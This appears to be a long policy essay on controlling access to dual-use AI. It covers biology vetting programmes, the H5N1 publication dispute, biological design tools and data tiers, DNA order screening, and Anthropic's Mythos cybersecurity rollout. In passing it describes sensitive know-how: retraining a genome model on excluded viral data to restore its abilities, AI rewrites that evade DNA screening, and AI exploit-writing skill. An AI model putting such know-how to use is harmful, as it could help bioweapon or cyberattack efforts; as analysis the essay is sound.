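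3. OpenAI reviews the case for access. If it applies the standards from the preview, it could refuse the group for weak safety oversight. Six people are unlikely to have their own system for detecting misuse by insiders, so the professor would have to rely on the university's.
4. OpenAI decides what level of access the group qualifies for. With Discovery the group could analyse its data and plan experiments, but it could not use GPT-6 Rosalind Research. If the project depends on questions that only the Research safeguards allow, this approval is partly a refusal.
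5. Once the model is active, the professor gives access to members of the group. They may not share their logins with a collaborator at another university, who would need a separate approval.

A group refused access should follow the instructions in the decision notice and can contact OpenAI's support staff if the next step is unclear. The group may also reapply, though OpenAI warns that this does not guarantee approval. The company describes no formal appeal and names no independent reviewer.

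The professor's one other option would be to apply to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which invites academic applicants whose projects would help to detect outbreaks or develop medical countermeasures. A drug against a virus might count. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company is also extending GPT-Rosalind to government and allied partners with approved health and biodefence missions. A university group would presumably need a partner agency to get access that way.

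At Anthropic, the professor might start with the wrong form. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers a discounted plan to principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, who can add their laboratory's researchers once the company has verified them. Researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. But when Anthropic announced this support in August, it was still limiting biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models. The professor could prove that the group was a real laboratory and get the discount, but its virology questions would still be blocked.

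The group must apply separately to the Life Sciences Verification Program for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* directs teams to the company's verification programmes if the public safeguards disrupt their legitimate work. In September, the group could have been excluded only because enrolment had not yet opened to the wider life science community. In December it can apply, but Anthropic could still reject it during vetting. The company's page for Mythos 5.2 invites applications but does not describe an appeal process.

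Approved users can also lose access. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, the company may limit, suspend or end a user's access if it suspects a violation, without having to prove one first. This is sensible in an emergency, since waiting for proof of a weapons project could mean acting too late, but suspicion is poor grounds for permanently banning a virology group, whose ordinary work may often look suspicious.

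A mistake in vetting also does more damage than a mistake by a classifier. If a classifier wrongly blocks a question, a research group can still ask the next one, but if its application is wrongly refused, it loses access to the model for the whole project. Wrongly accepting an attacker's application gives the attacker help with question after question. Since there are far fewer applications than requests, the companies could have a second person review each refusal.

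### What identity can establish

Users' intent is difficult to infer from their behaviour. Anthropic was confident enough to disrupt five cases of possible weapons work, but could not establish what the users wanted. In two of the cases, users made dangerous viruses more potent, which defensive researchers also sometimes do.

Anthropic was concerned about researchers linked to hostile states, and knowing users' names might not have been enough to exclude them. Such researchers could have real degrees, laboratories and publications, so an identity check would correctly confirm that they were scientists. A company would also have to judge their institution or their government.

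In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence now at the Council on Strategic Risks, called for limiting models with this level of biological ability to trusted researchers. He argued that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited weapons and that their researchers must not have access. A ban on these countries' researchers would stop at least the weapons scientists who apply under their own names. It would also exclude every cancer biologist in China, and it would not catch an insider at an approved American university.

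The rule in the first section for when to block helps show how good vetting has to be. Vetting lowers *p*, the probability that a request is harmful, but it may also raise *H*, the harm done by answering a harmful request, because an attacker who passes as a virologist probably has the laboratory and the skill to use the answer.

Suppose that answering a harmful virology request from the general public is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The developer should then block these requests if more than about one in 10,000 is harmful, so if one in 1,000 is harmful, it should block them all. Now suppose that answering a harmful request from a vetted user is five times as bad as answering one from the public. The threshold for vetted users falls to about one in 50,000. The developer should answer their requests if vetting cuts the harmful share to one in 100,000, but not if vetting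 cuts it only to one in 20,000, even though that is a 95% reduction from one in 1,000.

These figures are invented, and the real ones can't be estimated from Anthropic's five cases. But the cases suggest that checking only that an applicant is a working scientist might not lower *p* enough where the most serious threat comes from working scientists.

A user's identity and behaviour are more informative together than separately. A developer learns little when an anonymous user asks about growing a virus, but has reason to look more closely when the user asking was approved for research on plant genetics. It can notice the change of subject only if it has recorded what each user's work involves.

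*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, the 2025 proposal mentioned in the first section, would build this link into the model's safeguards by tying verified identity to categories of content. The developer would sort sensitive material into categories and decide what verification each one requires. The system would then identify the category of each request and check whether the user had clearance for it. Everyone could still ask about measles symptoms, but the virology group might get detailed answers about how viruses enter cells and none about toxins, while a toxicologist would have the opposite permissions.

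OpenAI's two tiers and Anthropic's separate programmes for biology and security divide access only coarsely. Finer categories would limit the damage from a stolen login, since the thief would get permissions for one field instead of all of biology. A company could also approve a small group for the narrow subject the group needs without having to trust it with everything.

The proposal would still need classifiers to decide which category a request belongs to, and these could make the same mistakes as the filters described in the previous section. Research also crosses categories. A virologist who discovers that a viral protein behaves like a toxin, for example, would need a second clearance partway through the project. Narrower categories would make this more common and create more paperwork for small groups. A workable scheme would probably need a few broad categories and a quick way for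 researchers to get clearance for another.

### Anthropic's own laboratory

Anthropic was doing its own biology work while outside biologists waited for access. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported on 18 September that the company had set up a laboratory and that its biological work had gone beyond computer evaluations. Anthropic has said it wants to make treatments for rare diseases possible.

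Anthropic had already published results that outsiders could not have obtained with its public model. When it launched Mythos 5.1, the company reported that it had given the model open-source tools for designing and folding proteins, then sent the resulting binders to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. On three targets, including a protein from the Nipah virus, the best designs bound ten times as strongly as the best entries in public competitions. Anthropic noted one exception, a competitor's design that bound to a different part of the Nipah protein and was about as good as its own.

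The public filter still blocked molecular design, so a protein designer at a university had to use an Opus model for work that Anthropic was doing with Mythos.

Some of this head start is hard to avoid. A developer has to find out what a model can do in biology before deciding who should have access to it. Laboratory tests are better evidence of this than written answers because, as the trials with novices showed, good performance in writing may not carry over to laboratory work. Anthropic can also supervise its own scientists more closely than a customer's. These are good reasons for a company to test its models in a laboratory, but they don't explain why it should also run a drug programme.

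Anthropic's drug programme creates a conflict of interest. The company decides which life scientists may use Mythos, and some of those scientists may be looking for the same treatments as its own staff. This could matter even if Anthropic acts in good faith. Any company that sells access loses money for each month it keeps a good laboratory waiting, but one that also develops drugs loses less, because the delay gives its own researchers more time.

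But Anthropic also has a commercial incentive to admit applicants. It earns money from the laboratories it admits, and a drug company that it keeps waiting can apply for GPT-Rosalind instead. The US government's involvement may also make it harder for Anthropic to favour itself, though the government has no evident duty to protect Anthropic's competitors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has refused or delayed an applicant for commercial reasons. However, outsiders would struggle to detect this, since a refusal on safety grounds could look the same to the applicant as a refusal to help a rival.

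Confidential data is a more immediate worry. A drug company's questions to Mythos could reveal which molecules it is working on, and Anthropic, a possible competitor, would keep those questions under its 30-day retention rule, though it has said it won't train on them. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should remove much of this problem by storing the records on infrastructure the customer controls and, by default, having the customer carry out any human review. Until that system is available, Anthropic lets eligible security customers keep their existing zero-data-retention agreements for Mythos 5.2, but it mentions no such exception for life scientists.

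Anthropic could deal with the conflict of interest in admissions by keeping its drug researchers out of decisions about applicants, and by publishing how many laboratories apply, how many it refuses and how long applicants wait. An outside reviewer with access to the refused applications could check whether Anthropic's possible competitors fare worse than other laboratories with similar safety controls.

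## Pathogen research, biological data and open design tools

Scientists and governments argued over who should see dangerous biological findings long before AI companies had models to restrict. In late 2011 an American advisory board recommended that two journals withhold details of research on bird flu, then changed its advice four months later. There are now similar arguments about biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. Universities make most of these tools, and anyone can download many of them, so there is often no company that could filter a request or vet a user.

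### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu can kill people but does not spread easily from one person to another. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each reported altering the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The results suggested that the virus could become able to spread easily between people. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier described his version as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

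Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. The answer mattered to health officials deciding how much vaccine to stockpile, and surveillance teams could now look for the mutations in birds. But the papers also explained how to make the viruses.

The US government had funded the research through its National Institutes of Health (NIH). It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises it on research that could be misused, whether and how the results should be published. The board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but omit the data that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never made such a recommendation before. The health department agreed and passed the advice to the researchers and editors. The advice was not binding, according to a timeline from the National Academies.

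According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the editors would consider leaving the data out only if flu researchers and surveillance laboratories around the world could still get it. The government therefore had to build something like the trusted access programmes that AI companies now run, deciding who had a legitimate need for the details, checking their credentials and delivering the data securely. When the board asked about progress in March 2012, officials had still not found a workable scheme, and many of the unresolved questions were legal.

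Meanwhile the World Health Organization (WHO) held a closed meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The 22 participants included the two researchers, their funders and the journals. IP-Watch's *WHO Group Keeps Lid On Bird Flu Lab Results* (2012) also lists bioethicists, directors of flu laboratories and the countries that had provided the viruses. The group preferred full publication, after a delay to prepare the public and review laboratory safety. It considered publishing redacted papers and sharing the omitted details separately, but The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reports that participants recognised such a scheme would be hard to set up quickly. The group's decision was not binding either. The Manitoban reported that Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, stood by the American board's advice.

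The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members read revised versions of the papers, questioned both researchers and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some revision. The papers came out in May and June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

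The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term. One of the researchers had explained that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations would improve surveillance, and the majority worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to withhold useful information. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's virus was about as harmful as the natural strain it came from, and that surveillance systems were too weak to make much use of this knowledge soon. All 18 members had the same evidence, and the board later wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

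The failure to build a sharing scheme probably mattered too. In 2011 the board had expected that selected scientists would get the details. By March, withholding them from the public would in practice have meant withholding them from surveillance laboratories as well, so redaction had a much greater downside even if the danger was unchanged.

In November 2012 the board described four features that would count towards restricting a future H5N1 paper: the research produces a more harmful virus, the harm could come soon, vaccines and drugs would be inadequate, and someone could misuse the findings with little further information and readily available skills. The last feature resembles uplift, because it concerns how much the paper itself would contribute. The board allowed that a paper with only some of the features might still warrant restriction, and that one very serious risk might outweigh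 everything else.

### The countries that supplied the viruses

Indonesian and Vietnamese scientists supplied the samples for the two studies and attended the Geneva meeting. Indonesia had already been in a dispute over the use of its viruses. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* dates the dispute to late 2006, when Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples with the WHO, reportedly because an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia objected that poor countries gave viruses away and then could not afford the products made from them. Indonesia's own account, *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism*, bases its position on countries' sovereignty over their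 biological materials and says most developing countries supported that position.

In 2011 WHO members agreed a framework that linked the sharing of flu viruses to the sharing of benefits such as vaccines. The H5N1 dispute began months later. *Laboratory created A(H5N1) viruses transmissible between ferrets* (2012), from the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, listed a threat to this framework among the issues at stake. Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, circulated Hammond's report *US sponsored risky H5N1 research may affect global flu virus framework* (2012) and objected to the American plan to give the results to a select group of laboratories.

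A supplier could understandably object, because Indonesia could have sent a virus abroad and then had the US government decide whether Indonesian health officials were allowed to know what made it dangerous. The American board's chair said that the board did not intend to keep information from people with a legitimate need or to let the United States dominate a global issue. But American officials were designing the scheme, and the supplying countries had no vote on the board. According to the National Academies, the health lawyer Lawrence Gostin called at one of their later meetings for an international process that would weigh the burdens on poorer countries that share specimens.

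Countries that supplied flu samples also had some leverage. If they distrusted the rules, they could stop sending samples, as Indonesia had done, and flu surveillance would get worse for everyone. Users whom an AI company turns away have no comparable leverage over it.

### Safeguards in biological design tools

Biological design tools raise the same problem and are harder to control. A university group can post a model online without asking anyone, whereas a journal editor can hold back a paper. The tools also typically take a protein sequence or molecular structure, so there may be no written request from which to infer the user's purpose.

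The *International AI Safety Report* states that only 3% of 375 such tools have any safeguards. The figure seems to come from a dataset by the research group Epoch AI, which Villalobos and Atanasov describe in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*. They collected information on more than 360 models, giving priority to recent ones that were especially capable, large or influential. They counted filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards, and found at least one in fewer than 3% of the models. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

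A larger survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, later found a similar figure. It searched for papers published since September 2024 and used language models to sort about 34,000 results and extract details. Of the 1,196 models it identified, 3.2% had a documented safeguard. The survey included general-purpose frontier models such as GPT-5.2, and 95% of these had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest, or about 17 models.

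The true share may be somewhat higher. Epoch AI's staff checked every safeguard that the software reported, but they reviewed only 72 models fully by hand, so they could have missed safeguards in the others. A developer may also restrict a tool without saying so in the paper.

Neither survey measured how dangerous the tools were. Many design tools do things like predict whether a small molecule will bind to a protein, and adding a safeguard to a harmless tool does not make anyone safer. Epoch AI also did not test whether the documented safeguards worked, so some may be useless.

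*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a separate study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, did try to assess potential for misuse. The researchers found 1,131 tools through published papers, expert suggestions and targeted searches. They shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier and chose 57 of these to cover a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse. They scored each of the 57 on those abilities and on how mature and available it was. Thirteen (23%) fell into the highest category, for which the index recommends action, and another 15 into a middle category. More than 60% of the 13 were open source.

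The 23% therefore applies to a group of tools that the researchers picked partly for their relevance to misuse. The 13 tools make up about 1% of all the tools they found, although some unscored tools might also have ranked highly. Availability seems to have counted towards a tool's score, which would help explain why so many high scorers were open. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* notes that the index does not disclose which 57 tools it assessed, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since an attacker could use the list to decide where to start.

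A high score also doesn't mean that a person with the tool could cause an outbreak. Someone would still have to build what the tool designed and get it to work, and the index did not measure how much the tools help with that. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that biological models are still poor at predicting the effects of viral mutations and at handling cases unlike their training data. But they can produce working designs. Zakaria cites researchers who used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the resulting viruses killed *E. coli* in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people and might one day treat bacterial infections.

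The two headline figures come from different samples, so they can't be combined to estimate how many dangerous tools lack safeguards. They still make it likely that developers release some tools of real concern without any safeguards. Zakaria points out that no one can recall an open tool after its release. The 57 tools alone came from 24 countries, so no single government could regulate all of their developers.

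### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers have tried to make open tools safer by excluding some data from training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its genome model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The company EvolutionaryScale also left certain viral data out of the training set for the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

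The omissions weakened both models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 became noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, while Evo 2 poorly predicted how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Later training can undo at least part of the effect. Some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data that its developers had excluded. It then got better at predicting human viruses it had not seen and at recognising variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity. The experiment did not show that the model could design a dangerous virus, or that it had caught up with a model trained on the data from the start. But it suggests that excluding data from an open model is more likely to delay a capable user than to stop one. *Deep Ignorance* found that language models were more resistant to retraining,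 although its tests were too different for a direct comparison.

General-purpose AI may reduce the skill needed for retraining. Teran reports that coding agents have made the software behind biological tools easier to use and can help write new tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining agents with biological tools may create abilities that do not appear when developers test either alone.

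An attacker would still need the data that a developer left out of a model. If anyone can download that data, leaving it out only creates some extra work for the next person.

### A proposal for tiers of pathogen data

More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on access to dangerous biological data after a 2025 conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues turned the idea into a scheme that assigns data to one of five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from it.

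| Level | What the data covers | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | None, though providers may monitor use |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
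| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to vaccines or drugs, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | Changes that make viruses with pandemic potential in humans more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance, inside a secure research environment with the strictest monitoring |

The scheme would cover only new data. In the United States, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the rules. A scientist planning an experiment would classify the expected data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

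Bloomfield and colleagues say less about who would approve each user of the data. In the secure environments, researchers and their institutions would sign agreements limiting them to approved projects. Applicants for access would have a guaranteed response time and a right of appeal. Research funders such as the NIH could begin a more cautious version without Congress by writing the first rules.

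In a secure research environment, scientists run their software where the data is stored instead of downloading the data. A virologist who wants to train a model on Level 3 data would prove their identity, have the project approved and send the code to run on a computer with no incoming internet connection. A reviewer would check the results and release only those that revealed neither the underlying data nor a dangerous design. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay in the environment.

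Health researchers in England already work this way, using OpenSAFELY to analyse patient records without taking copies. But training a large AI model takes far more computing power than most studies of patient records, and small laboratories could not afford to build a facility for it. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for one and users to help fund its running costs.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the scheme's main scientific weakness. They assume that a model needs data on how viruses behave, such as the results of infection experiments, before it can design more dangerous ones. They therefore place these data in the higher levels and plain genetic sequences in Level 1. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will do. If that approach keeps improving, the strictest controls will apply to the wrong data. The scheme also excludes existing data,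 so a developer could keep training on whatever is already public.

The scheme might have the same problems that scientists complain about in similar systems. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and researchers have accused them of making arbitrary or obscure decisions and of blocking research they disliked. Appeals are difficult or impossible. The proposed deadlines and appeals respond to these complaints, though an understaffed committee could still miss its deadlines. The proposal also includes facial recognition at Level 4, which many scientists would probably find intrusive.

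A supplier of virus samples could raise the same objection as in 2012. A laboratory in Jakarta might provide the virus for an American experiment and then need an American committee's permission to use the results. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This would help in an emergency, but vaccine research often has to start earlier. They also say the scheme can last only if other countries with major laboratories adopt similar rules. In a companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), Bloomfield, Black and colleagues ask governments to keep the restrictions narrow and reassess them regularly.

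### Screening DNA orders

A design can't infect anyone while it exists only on a computer. To test it, a scientist usually orders the DNA from a company, which can check the order before sending anything. The company compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This works whether the design came from an AI company's model, an open tool or a textbook. If a vaccine researcher's order looks suspicious, the DNA company can also ask the researcher about it, which is easier than guessing the intent behind a single question to a chatbot.

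AI has weakened the comparison step. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found AI could rewrite harmful proteins so that screening software did not flag their DNA, while the proteins kept their structure. The finding prompted work on better detection. Some specialists want screening to predict what a sequence would do instead of only measuring how closely it resembles something on a list. This is harder, and the AI models that could do it might be dual-use themselves.

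In the United States, screening of DNA orders has relied on a voluntary framework. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 4 February 2026. The bill would require DNA providers to screen orders and verify their customers. Teran, writing in the spring, called it the most significant policy development of the period but thought it unclear whether Congress would advance it. Analysts criticised its reliance on comparing sequences. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

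Even a voluntary check stops some people, but an attacker can look for a provider that doesn't run one. A law would require all American providers to run the check, but not foreign ones.

### Compared with a company's filter

The H5N1 board explained its decisions better than Anthropic has explained its biology filter. It published its votes and the dissenters' reasons, so a virologist who disagreed could see which claims to challenge. It also restricted much less, since in 2011 it wanted to remove only certain details from two papers, whereas Fable 5 at launch blocked nearly every question about biology.

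But the board was not fully open or independent. It met behind closed doors, relied partly on secret evidence, and advised the same government that had paid for the research. It also became involved only when the papers were ready for publication, when the viruses already existed. The board said that oversight should begin much earlier, as it would under the data proposal.

The companies have been much better at putting restrictions into practice. The US government could not set up a way to share two papers with selected scientists in about four months, while OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted whole organisations to their programmes. The companies' task was easier in one respect, because they can cut off a user's access to a model, but the government could not take back what a scientist had learned from a paper. A company can also revise a filter that is too strict or too loose. The board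 could not undo its decision to support publication, which was a good reason to take longer over it.

The research group that builds an open design tool usually decides whether to restrict it. The group may know a lot about proteins but little about weapons, and it has much to gain from releasing a tool that other scientists will use and cite. The first outsider with a chance to object may be a DNA provider asked to make one of the tool's designs.

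## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic judged that only the most skilled people could still beat the model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave about 50 organisations access for defensive work under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic could choose every user of the model, which a university cannot do when it posts a biological design tool online.

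### Who received the model, and on what terms

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to attack software. General improvements in coding and reasoning made it better at both exploiting and fixing vulnerabilities. The model improved most at writing exploits. Given vulnerabilities in part of the Firefox browser, the older Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, cite this skill as one of the main reasons for the model's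 limited release.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic. Seven are large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The others are the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Members could scan their own systems and open-source code, and could stage mock attacks to test their defences. They agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

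Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once those credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments used to measure text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

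On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. A week later it offered members an upgrade to Mythos 5. In August it began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot prompt the model themselves, so they cannot ask it for an exploit.

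Since October, Glasswing members have belonged to the Specialized Access tier of a larger vetting scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. As of December, Anthropic offers the newest model, Mythos 5.2, to organisations that pass its vetting, at about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

### What the model found

One of the first flaws that Anthropic made public had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system known for tight security and often used to run firewalls. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could have used the flaw to crash it remotely. Anthropic found the flaw by having Mythos Preview search the code about a thousand times, which cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. OpenBSD's maintainers have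 since fixed the flaw.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes running totals of candidate, confirmed and patched flaws. A candidate is a flaw that the model reports, and it is confirmed once one of six outside security firms reproduces it. Anthropic then tells the software's maintainers and counts the flaw as patched once they release a fix. The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, which also includes flaws found by other Claude models.

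| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by outside firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and found that 94% were real. Anthropic sends them the most serious candidates first, so the rate may be lower among the rest. The rows also overlap only partly, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

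The model is less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. In April, Anthropic wrote that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real, but kept the high or critical rating for only 1,094 of those (69%).

The most quoted figure comes from the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which Anthropic announced that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Anthropic did not say how many were candidates, confirmed flaws or patched flaws, so the total can't be compared with the table.

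### The argument for a head start

Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, and expected some of those models to reach attackers. Releasing Mythos Preview to defenders first would give them time to repair serious flaws before that happened. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, attackers and defenders would have started searching for flaws on the same day, and attackers need only one flaw that defenders haven't repaired.

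Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security specialists had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expect AI models to favour defenders in the long run too. They are less confident about the transition, when attackers could gain more if developers release such models carelessly.

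The plan works only if the people who learn of a flaw fix it quickly, the fix reaches the machines that run the software, and attackers are months away from a comparable model.

### How quickly the flaws were patched

Companies have done well using Mythos Preview on software they own. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle told Anthropic that it was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are the partners' accounts, relayed by Anthropic. They are consistent with earlier results from businesses that used the weaker Opus 4.7 on their own code and patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

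Open-source software is different because volunteers maintain much of it and did not ask for the scan. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they had no capacity to spare, and some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that there was "something fishy about the data".

Anthropic offered three explanations for why few of the reported flaws were known to be fixed. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days before details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count of fixes was probably too low. The company also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

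Five months later, the first explanation looks weaker. Known patches had risen more than sixfold, but reports had tripled, so the patched share had only gone from 6% to 12%. The 1,596 reports from before 22 May were all at least 164 days old by then. Even if every known patch had fixed a flaw from those early reports, 61% of them would still have been unpatched. Some of that 61% may have been false reports that needed no patch, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the early reports without an outside check, but maintainers have to spend time on false reports too.

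Anthropic's two-week average for repairing a serious flaw is more encouraging, presumably because it covers only repaired flaws.

Reports of flaws are also delayed before they reach maintainers. About 4,100 of the confirmed flaws had not been reported through the reviewed route by November. Some turned out to be known already, but Anthropic says limited capacity has held up many others. Meanwhile, it has to guard a list of serious, unrepaired flaws that intelligence services would want to steal.

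The initial funding did not match this problem well. Credits for running the model pay for finding more flaws, while a volunteer with 40 reports to read mainly needs time or paid help. Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, partly addresses this by supporting organisations that patch open-source projects, although it also pays in credits.

### Whether the repairs reach users

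Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, but warns that users may not have installed it. Anthropic has no figure for how many have.

A flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, could have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have repaired the library, but a device that uses it is safe only once its manufacturer has included the repair in an update and the owner has installed that update, which may never happen for a cheap router.

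Publishing a patch can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can study the change to find the vulnerability it fixes. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for vulnerabilities that were already public but not yet widely patched. Attackers with a similar model would do this faster, leaving users less time to update. Defenders' advantage in software compared with biology is therefore smaller than the time it takes vendors to release a patch would suggest.

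### How far behind the rivals were

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that a rival would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar security skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the UK's AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in three of ten. No earlier model had completed it. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter exercises.

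AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the following scores.

| Test | Newer Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| A second simulated network that no model had completed before | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |
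| Six tasks that take human experts eight hours or more, with a limit on the text the model could process | All six solved every time | Five solved every time, and the sixth every time without the limit |

Mythos Preview was probably the stronger model, but not by much. Each model had only ten attempts, so the difference between six successes and three could be luck. The tests are also weak evidence of how either model would perform against well-defended targets, because the simulated networks were small and had no active defences, and the model started with a foothold inside.

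Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore much shorter than it had predicted. The pace of progress may explain why such leads are short. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, a developer six months behind would be little more than one doubling behind.

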